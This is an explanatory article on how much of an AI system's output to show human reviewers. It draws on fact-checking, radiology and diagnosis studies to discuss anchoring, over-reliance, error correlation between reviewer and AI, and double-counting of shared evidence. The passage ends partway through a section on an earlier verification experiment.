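# Partial and conditional disclosure of AI outputs to human reviewers

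## What a reviewer can be shown

People increasingly judge cases that an AI system has already assessed. A radiologist reads a scan after software has scored it, or a fact-checker rates a sentence after a language model has researched it. The reviewer is the person who makes or confirms the judgment, and the system's designer has to decide how much of the AI's output the reviewer sees. Partial disclosure means showing some components of the output and hiding others in every case. Conditional disclosure means showing output only under some condition, such as when the reviewer asks for it. Both are meant to let the reviewer benefit from the AI's work and still be able to notice its errors.

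*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of people who rate the accuracy of chatbot answers, includes an example of an AI's whole output. In the example, a fact-checker has to rate a chatbot's sentence saying that strawberries provide a significant part of the vitamin C a person needs each day, and the AI has checked the same sentence.

The AI first splits the sentence into two claims, that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant portion of the daily requirement. It then runs web searches on both. The queries and the snippets they return are the search results. The AI selects three verbatim quotations from the snippets and provides links. According to a scientific article on berries, fresh strawberries generally contain 5 to 50 milligrams of vitamin C per 100 grams. According to a health-advice page, adults need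 40 milligrams a day. The US Department of Agriculture's food database lists 58.8 milligrams per 100 grams. The search results and quotations are both evidence, meaning material the AI has found or computed that bears on the case. In other tasks, the evidence might be the weight of each feature, such as a patient's age, in a prediction.

A reviewer can also be shown the AI's conclusions, which consist of an explanation, a recommendation and a confidence level. The explanation is a short argument for each claim: adults need 40 milligrams, and 100 grams of strawberries provide 58.8, so strawberries count as a good source. The recommendation is the AI's verdict, in this case "Accurate". Confidence is the AI's stated probability that the verdict is right, here "high (95%)". Jain and colleagues calculated it by running the model 50 times on each sentence, discarding runs with formatting errors,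 and taking the share of the remaining runs that agreed with the majority. A confidence figure helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

The quotations include information that the explanation leaves out. The berry article gives a range that starts at 5 milligrams per 100 grams, an eighth of what an adult needs. A fact-checker who has only the quotations will probably notice the range and have to decide whether the word "significant" still fits. The explanation uses only the 58.8 figure, so it doesn't prompt that question, though the verdict may still be right.

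With these components a designer can build quite different screens for the same sentence.

| Design | What the fact-checker sees besides the sentence |
|---|---|
| Full disclosure | Search results, the three quotations, the explanation, "Accurate", "high (95%)" |
| No disclosure | Nothing from the AI; the fact-checker searches the web alone |
| Partial disclosure | For example, the search results and quotations only |
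| Conditional disclosure | For example, nothing at first, then the full output if the fact-checker asks for it |

A designer can show a component of the AI's output less precisely instead of removing it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested a "stoplight" on people who were checking statements. Instead of the AI's exact probability that a statement was true, participants saw one of three values (24%, 57% or 81%), corresponding to red, yellow and green. A reviewer can also learn something when the output is hidden. If a fact-checker knows that the AI's verdict appears only when its confidence is above 90%, a missing verdict is a sign that the AI was unsure.

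### Which components, and on what trigger

The designer chooses which components to show and, separately, what has to happen before they appear.

Disclosure may depend on the AI's own confidence. For example, a system might print a warning whenever confidence falls below 70%, so the fact-checker would get no warning about strawberries. Jain and colleagues also used confidence to decide which sentences went to people at all. With their cut-off of 62%, the AI's verdict on the strawberries would have stood without human review. A more elaborate system uses a learned rule, in which a program estimates from records of earlier decisions whether advice would help on the current case and shows the advice only if it would.

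The reviewer's own actions can also trigger disclosure. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes "on demand" designs, in which the recommendation appears only on request, and "update" designs, in which the reviewer commits to a provisional answer before seeing the AI's. A system can also show nothing unless the two answers conflict. If the AI has rated a claim accurate, for example, a fact-checker sees an alert after entering "Inaccurate" but not after entering "Accurate".

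Any component can go with any trigger. A screen might show the quotations from the start and withhold the verdict until the fact-checker has answered. The choice of components and the choice of trigger protect the reviewer in different ways. If the fact-checker only ever sees quotations, the verdict can influence the rating only to the extent that the quotations reveal it. If the fact-checker sees the verdict after giving a provisional answer, it can influence only the final answer. This is why *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recommends that hospitals have clinicians record their own judgment in every case before they see the AI's, so that there is an uninfluenced record to compare with it.

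The AI also has to give its answer before it sees the reviewer's. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial in which clinicians and a language model both worked on diagnoses. The model reproduced every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, and in 3% when it answered first. Agreement from a model that answers second is therefore largely a repetition of the reviewer's own answer, not independent confirmation of it.

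### Why a visible verdict weakens the check

Suppose the AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 sentences and the fact-checker, working alone, is wrong on 200. If their mistakes are independent, the fact-checker will also be wrong on about 20 of the AI's 100 errors and catch the other 80. Now suppose the fact-checker sees the AI's verdicts and adopts them all. The fact-checker's accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but the number of AI errors caught falls from 80 to zero, a loss that measuring accuracy alone would miss.

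The reviewer is no longer independent of the AI, because the reviewer's chance of error on a case now depends on whether the AI erred on it. Researchers measure this dependence as an error correlation, which is zero when the two are independent. Independence is also needed when one AI model checks another. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), such oversight depends on the check remaining informative when the model under review is wrong. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adds that independence is a property of a pair, never of one party. A good reviewer may be independent of one AI and not of another, and reading an AI's verdict before forming a view changes how independent the reviewer is of that AI.

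Hiding the AI's verdict cannot make a reviewer's errors fully independent of the AI's, because some cases are hard for both. Amoei and colleagues note that in screening mammography, the lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI. A designer can only avoid adding to this overlap in errors, and showing the verdict adds to it in several ways.

Anchoring is the best known of these effects. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), following the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, defines it as the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), the anchor is the AI's decision, and people explore fewer alternatives to it. A fact-checker who might have hesitated over the word "significant" instead starts from the AI's verdict of "Accurate" and needs a reason to change it. Anchoring can also distort later measurements. *Just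 Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) examines how far people's labels overlap with a language model's when they can see the model's suggestions as they label texts. If an organisation then grades the model against those human labels, the model's score depends partly on its own suggestions.

People also work less hard when they can see the AI's probability. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, participants who saw it spent about 45 seconds on each statement, compared with 48 seconds without it, and reported using outside sources on 63% of statements instead of 69%. These drops are modest, but participants took about 40% less time when the AI gave a statement a 100% chance of being true than when it gave even odds. Some of that gap is probably because the statements were easier, since participants did slightly better on the AI's confident cases even when they could not see its probability.

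Reviewers may also use their remaining effort only to confirm the verdict they were shown. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven Decision Support*, uses the term fixation for when a person searches for evidence to support one hypothesis without considering others. With "Accurate" already on the screen, the fact-checker looks for a number above 40 milligrams, finds 58.8 and stops, without considering the 5 milligrams shown a few lines away.

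### Following too much and following too little

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means not following it when it is right. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-supported fact-checking, also counts inappropriately delegating a decision to the AI as over-reliance.

Over-reliance is hard to observe because a fact-checker who agrees with an AI's wrong verdict may have followed the AI or may have made the same mistake unaided. Jain and colleagues therefore identify over-reliance only if reviewers with the AI's help did worse on the sentences it got wrong than other reviewers did without it. Miller uses a simpler definition that counts any acceptance of a wrong recommendation as over-reliance.

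Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of instruction in AI literacy, worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group got sound suggestions, and the other got suggestions in which the researchers had planted clinically significant errors. Amoei and colleagues report that the second group's accuracy was 14 to 18 percentage points lower. This gap combines the harm of bad suggestions with the loss of good ones, so it does not measure how the physicians would have done alone. It does show that their accuracy depended heavily on whether the AI was right, a dependence that a second check is supposed to avoid.

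Reviewers are shown some of the AI's output because those who see none of it miss things that the AI has found. When Agarwal and colleagues left every decision to people, accuracy was 68.9% without the AI's probability and 72.3% with it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of diagnosis, clinicians with conventional resources scored 75% on average, and those who worked with an AI scored 82% or 85%, depending on whether the clinician or the AI went first. Both studies measured performance, which can improve even as reviewers become less independent, as it did for the fact-checker who copied every verdict. Still, a patient would care more about getting the right diagnosis than about how independently the doctor reached it.

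Partial disclosure can also lead people to trust an AI too little. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who checked an AI's answers using retrieved passages tended to under-rely on it, while those given the AI's explanations relied on it more and were worse at detecting its errors.

### Information against independence

In theory the blank screen should never win. A reviewer who weighs information perfectly can ignore whatever is useless, so extra output does no harm. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, ask what changes when people fall short of that. They write the value of the AI's signal A to a person who already has information H as

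v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

where v is the most that a body of information could reduce the person's expected loss. This value is never negative. From it they subtract a penalty for the way people really use the signal, and showing the signal does harm whenever the penalty is the larger of the two.

The penalty they study comes from double-counting. Suppose the fact-checker starts from even odds and has already found the Agriculture Department's figure, which favours "Accurate" by 4 to 1. A source with much lower amounts favours the opposite answer by 6 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 6, or a 40% chance that the sentence is accurate. The AI's verdict then appears, but it rests on the same Agriculture Department page, so it adds no new information. A fact-checker who takes it for a separate opinion multiplies by 4 again, gets 16 to 6, or a 73% chance, and switches to "Accurate".

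How much this matters depends on how much information the person and the AI share. In the model, when the overlap is small, people gain from seeing the AI's signal even though they double-count. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and withholding its signal is best until the AI improves. When it is large, assistance never helps, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. The results of Agarwal and colleagues are consistent with the small-overlap case. Among statements of the same truth value, the correlation between their participants' unaided assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20, and full disclosure of the AI's probability was the best policy for the statements that people handled. But once the AI decided the cases it was confident about by itself, showing its probability on the rest raised overall accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which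 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Amin and colleagues compare a person who sees the AI's signal, a person who doesn't, and the AI alone. Partial disclosure adds another option, which is to show the fact-checker the AI's quotations without its verdict. The fact-checker can then see that the AI found the same Agriculture Department page, and has no reason to count it twice. But if the AI failed to find a better source on strawberries, a fact-checker who reads only what it found will still miss that source.

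## How independence is measured

A measure of independence compares how often the AI and the fact-checker both get a sentence wrong with how often they would if their errors were unrelated. For example, when the AI overlooks a better source on strawberries and the fact-checker relies on the AI's quotations, both get the sentence wrong and nobody notices.

Call the AI's error rate p and the reviewer's q. If the two are independent, both are wrong on a share pq of the cases. More generally, for a yes-or-no judgment,

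P(both wrong) = pq + r·√(p(1−p)q(1−q)),

where r is the error correlation. Suppose again that the AI is wrong on 10% of cases and the reviewer on 20%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2% of cases. If r is 0.3, the formula adds 0.3 × 0.12, or 3.6 percentage points, and both are wrong on 5.6%. Neither has become less accurate, but out of 100 AI errors the reviewer now catches 44, where an independent reviewer would catch 80.

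The correlation also shows up as a gap between two error rates. This reviewer is wrong on 56% of the cases that the AI gets wrong and on 16% of those it gets right. Writing a and b for these two rates,

r = (a − b)·√(p(1−p) / (q(1−q))),

which here is 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.3. Anyone can therefore work out r from a study that reports the AI's accuracy, and the reviewers' accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

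With these error rates, r cannot exceed about 0.67, the value at which the reviewer misses every AI error. A correlation of 0.3 is therefore almost halfway between an independent check and one that catches none of the AI's errors.

Researchers who compare image-recognition models with people use a close relative of r called error consistency. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) calculates it with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement:

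κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two judges agree on a case here if both are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is how often independent judges of the same accuracy would agree. Kappa corrects for it because accurate judges agree most of the time simply by being right. In an example from *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), two independent observers who are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of cases. For the reviewer and AI above, agreement is 74% if they are independent and 81% if r is 0.3. With that 7-point rise, the number of AI errors that get through almost triples, and kappa goes from 0 to 0.28.

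In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) interpret kappa as the probability that one judge copies the other's answer. This holds when the two judges are equally accurate and the one who copies otherwise answers independently. Estimating kappa reliably takes many trials. In their simulations with a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide after 400 trials. An AI that is wrong on 10% of cases makes only 40 errors in 400 trials, so most experiments on AI advice are probably too small to measure independence well.

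### People and AI err alike without any contact

Two raters can reach a kappa of 0.3 without either copying the other. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of image recognition, reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and AI models that worked separately. In *HumanVQA* (2026), where people and 20 models answered questions about pictures, the highest agreement between a model and the human consensus was about 0.4. People agreed more with each other, up to 0.63 between one participant and the rest.

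The AI's and the reviewer's errors can be correlated simply because some cases are hard for both. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 cases are hard and 800 are easy. The AI is wrong on 40% of the hard cases and 2.5% of the easy ones, and the reviewer on 60% and 10%, so their overall error rates are 10% and 20%. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on 48 hard cases and 2 easy ones. That is 50 cases in all, compared with the 20 expected if their errors were independent across all cases. The correlation between their errors (r) is therefore 0.25, even though neither has seen the other's answers.

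People and AI can find different cases hard, which makes a second check worthwhile. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examines 26 breast cancers that either an AI or the human readers of a mammogram had missed. The median size was 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those the readers missed. The researchers picked these cancers because the AI and the readers had disagreed about them, so the sample can't show how often the two miss the same cancer.

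To judge a disclosure design, then, one needs to know how far it raises r above its level when reviewers work unaided.

### What studies measure instead

Most experiments on AI advice use other measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI when it is right and resist it when it is wrong. The table lists the main measures in those experiments. The last column applies each one to the reviewer from the first example (r = 0.3), assuming the reviewer sees the AI's answer and ignores it completely.

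| Measure | What it counts | Experiments using it (of 22) | Score of a reviewer who ignores the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | Final answers that are right | 16 | 80% |
| Over-reliance | Wrong AI answers that the reviewer's final answer matches | 13 | 56% |
| Under-reliance | Right AI answers that the final answer departs from | 8 | 16% |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's | 8 | 81% |
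| Switching | First answers changed after seeing the AI's | 8 | 0% |
| Relative AI reliance | Wrong first answers changed to match a right AI | 10 | 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against a wrong AI | 9 | 100% |
| Effect on accuracy | Accuracy with AI minus accuracy without it | About 5 | 0 points |

The over-reliance score of 56% is misleading because this reviewer did not rely on the AI at all. The reviewer and the AI made the same mistakes on the same hard cases. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) therefore leaves out cases where a person's own first answer already matches the AI's.

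Measures of this kind require recording the reviewer's answer before the advice appears. Relative self-reliance, for instance, is how often reviewers keep their answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. It is a good test of whether seeing the AI's advice spoils right answers, but it leaves out every case where both were wrong from the start, and those are the errors that a second check fails to catch. The reviewer in the table scores 100% on 44 cases, while the other 56 AI errors go through.

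Another limitation is that results from these experiments may not carry over to ordinary software. To get a first answer, researchers have to make people commit to one before they see the AI's, as 20 of the 22 experiments did. This is itself a form of conditional disclosure, and a reviewer who has already committed to an answer may treat advice quite differently from one who sees the AI's answer at the start.

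A control group solves both problems. If unaided reviewers are wrong on 56% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, and reviewers who see its answers are wrong on 70% of them, then seeing the answers raised the error rate by 14 percentage points, regardless of what each reviewer was thinking. Jain and colleagues compared assisted and unassisted fact-checkers this way. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) made the same comparison, and in its second study, participants who could ask for AI advice were about 18 percentage points less accurate than those who had no AI. Agreement rates alone could not have shown that the advice did harm. If researchers also compare the two groups on the cases that the AI gets right, they can calculate r with and without the advice.

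### Why the correlation needs the error rate beside it

A reviewer's decisions can improve even as their errors become more correlated with the AI's. For example, a fact-checker who becomes more accurate by adopting every AI verdict has an error correlation of 1 with the AI. This is a loss only if someone relies on the fact-checker to catch the AI's mistakes.

A low correlation may only mean that the reviewer is careless. Suppose the reviewer with r = 0.3 gets tired and decides half of the cases by tossing a coin. The correlation drops to 0.13, which looks like a gain in independence. The reviewer now catches 47 of the AI's 100 errors instead of 44, but wrongly rejects 297 of its 900 right answers instead of 144. A reviewer who tosses a coin for every case is fully independent of the AI but useless as a check. A design that lowers r by making reviewers guess more has not improved the check,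 so r means little without the reviewer's own error rate.

Well-calibrated confidence is no substitute for knowing how judges' errors are correlated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider fixed rules for turning calibrated probabilities from two or more judges into a yes or a no, such as averaging them, taking a majority vote or siding with the most confident judge. Unless a rule practically always defers to the same judge, it will do worse on some sets of cases than the least accurate judge would alone.

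Calibration describes each judge separately. When an AI gives a probability of 80%, it may be right in 80% of all such cases but in only half of those that the reviewer disputes. The one safe exception is a probability of 100%, because a calibrated judge who gives it is always right. In all other cases, a guarantee requires either independent errors or data on when each party errs given what the other has said. Peng and colleagues think getting the data is more realistic, since nobody can ensure that a person and an algorithm err independently.

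### Counting the same evidence twice

Correlation neglect is the habit of treating overlapping sources as if they were independent. The fact-checker who counted the Agriculture Department's figure twice made this mistake.

Amin and colleagues measure the overlap with a coefficient λ, the share of the AI's pieces of information that the person already has. In their model a person estimates a quantity, such as the vitamin C in a strawberry, and wants the smallest squared error. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H that of the person's own information and τ_A that of the AI's, where precision is one divided by the variance. Working alone, the person has an expected loss of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). A person who sees the AI's estimate and ignores the overlap has a loss of

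1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The term 1/T is the loss if the AI's information really were all new. The other term is the price of the overlap.

When τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, the person's loss alone is 0.5. If the person already has 70% of the AI's information, an AI with a precision of 0.5 raises that loss to 0.512, so the person would do better without it. With a precision of 1, the assisted person's loss is 0.489, which is lower than the 0.5 that the person or the AI would have alone. With a precision of 1.2, the assisted person's loss is 0.477, but the AI's loss alone is 0.455, so it would be better to use the AI alone. At this overlap, showing the AI's estimate is the best choice only if the AI's precision is between 0.8 and about 1.06. If the person already has less than half of the AI's information, even a weak AI helps.

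A better AI doesn't necessarily overlap less with what the reviewer already knows. Amin and colleagues show that if an AI improves by drawing more information from the same pool, the share of its information that the reviewer already knows stays about the same. That share would change only if the AI drew on a different pool, such as a new kind of scan or records the reviewer has never seen.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the same group's earlier model to yes-or-no decisions. It adds a second trait, trust, which is the weight a person gives the AI's information relative to the weight it deserves. For someone who ignores overlap completely, a stronger AI can lower accuracy once the overlap, λ, exceeds 1 minus half the trust. That threshold is 50% at full trust and about 87% for a person who gives the AI only a quarter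 of the proper weight. Distrust, which most studies treat as an error, can therefore partly cancel the double-counting.

Kong and colleagues then estimated trust from ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The AI's help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet people gave its information only about 0.285 of the proper weight. GPT-4o alone did better than people assisted by it. In a simulation, the right amount of trust added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. Overlap was too low to tell how well people noticed it, so the data is better evidence of under-weighting than of double-counting.

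### The radiology experiment

The best evidence of double-counting by professionals comes from a study of chest X-rays. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess 324 past patients of Stanford's hospital system. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They knew that the AI had been trained only on X-rays. Accuracy here means agreement with the average view of five chest specialists.

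To see how advice changes a judgment, researchers need the same person to assess the same patient with and without it. Thirty-three radiologists assessed 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the AI's earlier answers. Another 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The remaining 159 saw each patient once.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and seeing its probabilities moved their own estimates 18% closer to the AI's. On average, this did not make them significantly more accurate, whereas clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by 4%. The gains and losses from AI assistance cancelled out. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and got worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. A person who combined the information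 correctly would not have got worse on average in any part of the range.

The researchers compared several models of how the radiologists might have combined the two sources. In all of them, the log-odds that a radiologist reports are a weighted sum,

b × (what the AI's probability adds) + d × (the radiologist's own log-odds),

and both weights are 1 for someone who reasons perfectly. The model that fitted best by a wide margin was one in which radiologists treat the AI's probability as unrelated to what they saw in the X-ray themselves. Its estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and also misjudged what it was telling them.

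This can push a judgment the wrong way. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain condition, a radiologist puts the chance at 60% for this patient, and the AI's estimate is 30%. Compared with 10%, the AI's estimate looks like a reason to go higher, and with the estimated weights, the radiologist would move from 60% to about 67%. But the AI's estimate is based on the same X-ray and is much lower than the radiologist's, which is probably a reason to go lower. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists in the study raised their own on average, although the correct adjustment would have been downward.

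Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, ignoring the overlap points a radiologist in the wrong direction. In those assessments, access to the AI raised the average error by 0.042, compared with an overall average of 0.22. In another 25.1%, where the model predicts a benefit, the average error fell by 0.095. In the rest, it rose by 0.032. They conclude that most patients are best assessed either by the AI alone or by a radiologist who doesn't see its output.

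The experiment measured accuracy and how people revise their beliefs, but did not report an error correlation. It does show that the radiologists' judgments overlapped with the AI's from the start. Among patients with the same correct diagnosis, radiologists who had not seen the AI's probability still gave higher probabilities where the AI did. The AI was a 2019 academic image classifier that gives only a number, and people may respond differently to a written argument. However, the low weight people put on the AI is not limited to numeric output. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants received qualitative recommendations and also kept weight on their own first assessment, even though the AI was often more accurate.

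### Errors that reviewers share with each other

Hospitals often ask for a second opinion, and its value depends on whether the reviewers make errors independently of each other. Reviewers can be independent of an AI without being independent of each other. Doctors who learned from the same textbook may all miss the same tumours even if they have never used an AI. If they all copy one AI, they will all make its errors.

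*Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the errors that reviewers share. In the first study, 336 medical trainees with no experience of reading scans judged whether lung nodules on 30 CT scans were malignant. The AI was right on 25 of the 30. The researchers split the trainees into four groups of 84. One group saw the AI's output during a short training session, one during the diagnosis itself, one both times and one never. The researchers then formed every possible committee of three within each group, let the majority decide, and compared each committee's accuracy with what it would have been if its members' errors were independent.

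| When trainees saw the AI | One trainee | Majority of three | Majority if errors were independent | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 points |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 points |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 points |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 points |

Trainees who saw the AI's output during diagnosis made more independent errors than those who never saw it, even though they all consulted the same AI. This is probably because the AI corrected them on scans that misled almost everyone, so their remaining errors were more scattered. Training with the AI, by contrast, made individuals a little better but their errors slightly more alike.

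He and colleagues also counted, for each mistake a trainee made, how many others in the group made it too. The average was 47.1 in the group that never saw the AI and 25.7 in the group that saw it during diagnosis. Part of this difference arose because the second group made fewer mistakes. If errors had fallen on scans at random, the averages would have been about 27 and 20. Shared errors were therefore about 1.8 times as common as expected by chance in the first group and 1.3 times in the second, a real improvement but a smaller one than the difference in raw counts.

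The trainees' correlation with the AI can also be calculated from the published figures. Trainees who saw the AI only during diagnosis were wrong on 33.3% of the scans it got wrong and 22.8% of those it got right, which gives an r of about 0.09. For those who also trained with it, the rates were 34.5% and 15.5%, and r is about 0.18. The group that also trained with the AI was therefore twice as correlated with it, even though that group's members were the closest to independent of each other. They caught almost the same share of the AI's errors as the other group, and their correlation was higher mainly because they made fewer mistakes where the AI was right. Both values are based on only five AI errors, and without the unaided trainees' results on the same five scans, there is no way to tell whether seeing the AI raised the correlation.

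## Sources found by the AI, shown without its verdict

An AI fact-checker does its research before it reaches a verdict, so a designer can show reviewers the research without the verdict. Reviewers then don't have to find sources themselves, but they still have to decide what the sources prove.

Jain and colleagues tested this design in the study that supplied the strawberry example. Their AI is a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on fact-checks written by people. As in the example, it identifies the claims in each sentence, searches for evidence, quotes what it finds, writes an explanation and gives a verdict. Each query returns about five results, and a sentence counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

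The design cuts off the AI's output after the quotations, so the reviewer sees the search queries, the results and a numbered list of quotations with links. A program checks that every quotation appears word for word in the snippets, so the AI cannot make one up. The AI can still quote a bad source or a passage that doesn't address the question, and the screen warns reviewers about both.

### The fact-checking experiment

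Jain and colleagues took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and unaided crowdworkers on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5%, while the majority vote of several unaided crowdworkers was right on 71.3%. Because people did better than the AI on these 280 sentences, the researchers used them to compare ways of helping people check the AI's answers.

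Ten new groups of about 72 crowdworkers each then rated the sentences. One group had no help from the AI, one saw only the search results, and one saw the search results with the selected quotations. Six groups saw some combination of the verdict, the confidence and the explanation with its sources. The last group saw a debate made up of two complete outputs, one with the case that the sentence was accurate and one with the case that it was inaccurate. Everyone could also search the web independently.

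The group with quotations was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group. Quotations were the only one of the nine kinds of help that raised accuracy significantly. Accuracy was 68.7% with search results alone and 64.9% with the debate, the lowest of all.

The study's main chart gives the unaided group's accuracy as 69.3%, but the appendix gives it as 67.3%. The group was right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Weighted by the AI's 60.5% accuracy, these average 67.4%, so the chart's figure is probably a mistake. If it were correct, the quotations would have added 4 points instead of 6.

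The averages hide large differences between the sentences that the AI got right and those it got wrong.

| What raters saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Error correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.10 |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 0.17 |
| The same, plus explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | about 0.44 |

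The study does not report the correlations, which come from applying the formula for r to its figures. The 45% follows from the other two numbers in its row.

Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. The explanation and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but did so much harm when it was wrong that the overall gain was no longer significant. Jain and colleagues found over-reliance in three groups, which did significantly worse than the unaided group on sentences the AI got wrong. One group saw the explanation and verdict, one saw those plus the confidence figure, and one saw only the verdict and confidence figure. Raters who saw only the verdict, or an explanation with no verdict, also did worse on these sentences, but the difference was small enough that it could have been chance.

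Showing raters only the search results made no significant difference, and neither did showing them the debate. The raters may have ignored both. The debate had twice as much text as any other version, and nobody had trained the AI to argue both sides.

The case for quotations is weaker than the table suggests. The p-value for the overall gain was 0.023, which is respectable for a single comparison, but the study made nine comparisons with the unaided group, and a standard correction for that many would require about 0.006. The table's "no detectable harm" also doesn't rule out harm. Judging by the precision of the study's other estimates, quotations could have lowered raters' scores on the AI's wrong answers by 5 or 6 points without the experiment detecting it.

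### More correlated, but no worse as a check

With quotations, the gap between raters' accuracy on the AI's right and wrong answers widened from 9.8 to 15.3 points, and r rose from 0.10 to 0.17. The raters' errors therefore became more like the AI's, even though they never saw its verdict. This inference is rough, and the study did not test whether the gap widened by more than chance. With groups this small, it may not have.

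If the increase in correlation is real, quotations produced it by leading raters to reject fewer of the AI's correct verdicts, without letting through more of its errors. Of the 280 verdicts, about 111 were wrong and 169 right. At the rates in the table, an unaided rater would miss 43 of the wrong verdicts and reject 49 of the right ones. A rater with quotations would miss 40 and reject 35, and a rater who also had the explanation and verdict would miss 61 and reject 24.

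When an unaided rater agreed with the AI, the AI was right about 74% of the time. This rose to 77% when raters saw quotations and fell to 71% when they saw the explanation and verdict. Raters with quotations are therefore a better second check on these sentences, although the unaided raters were more independent.

Jain and colleagues point out that they sorted cases by whether the AI's final verdict was correct, and that an AI can collect sound evidence and then misread it. The strawberry quotations would have been just as useful if the AI had concluded "Inaccurate". Some of the "AI wrong" cases probably combined good quotations with a wrong verdict, which would help explain why quotations did so little harm. A better test would sort cases by whether the quotations themselves were misleading.

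### Raters with more incentive or more practice

In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their answers right. The bonus did not significantly raise overall accuracy, but unaided raters did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong, getting 67.1% right instead of 61.4%. With the bonus, raters who saw quotations scored 72.4% and unaided raters 68.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters who saw the AI's explanation and verdict still relied on them too much, following wrong verdicts despite the bonus.

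Nor did the quotations save time. Every form of help made raters slower than working alone, and search results without quotations slowed them most.

Jain and colleagues then built a combined system that kept the AI's verdict on every sentence where its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of raters who saw quotations for the rest. It was right on 91.3% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 89.3% for the same system with unaided raters and 87.7% for the AI alone. But the votes with quotations came from a later round open to everyone who had taken part before, so these raters had also had more practice.

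A third wave of experiments suggests that practice mattered a great deal. Unaided raters from the same pool were now right on 74.1% of the 280 difficult sentences, slightly more than the less practised raters had been with quotations. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, were right on only 70.0%, significantly fewer than unaided raters. The combined system's accuracy was 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who saw quotations, so practice probably explains much of the earlier 2-point advantage.

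Experienced raters may have learned to find what the AI would have found for them. If so, quotations are most useful to beginners, and an organisation that measures the benefit of quotations only once, with new staff, will overestimate their benefit in later years. The harm from the full output did not fade in the same way.

All these comparisons use only sentences the AI was unsure about. About 125 of its 236 errors were on sentences above the cut-off, where its verdict stood without review. When nearly all of the AI's runs agree on a wrong verdict, the quotations behind it may well be more convincing, and the results for the 280 sentences don't show how well a reader would handle such quotations.

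### Passages compared with explanations

An earlier experiment by Si, Goyal and colleagues, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), found a similar pattern with a weaker AI. Eighty crowdworkers each judged 20 claims that other people had written from Wikipedia articles to fool readers. For each claim, a search program retrieved the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) read them and wrote a short explanation that included its verdict. The verdict was right on 78% of the claims.

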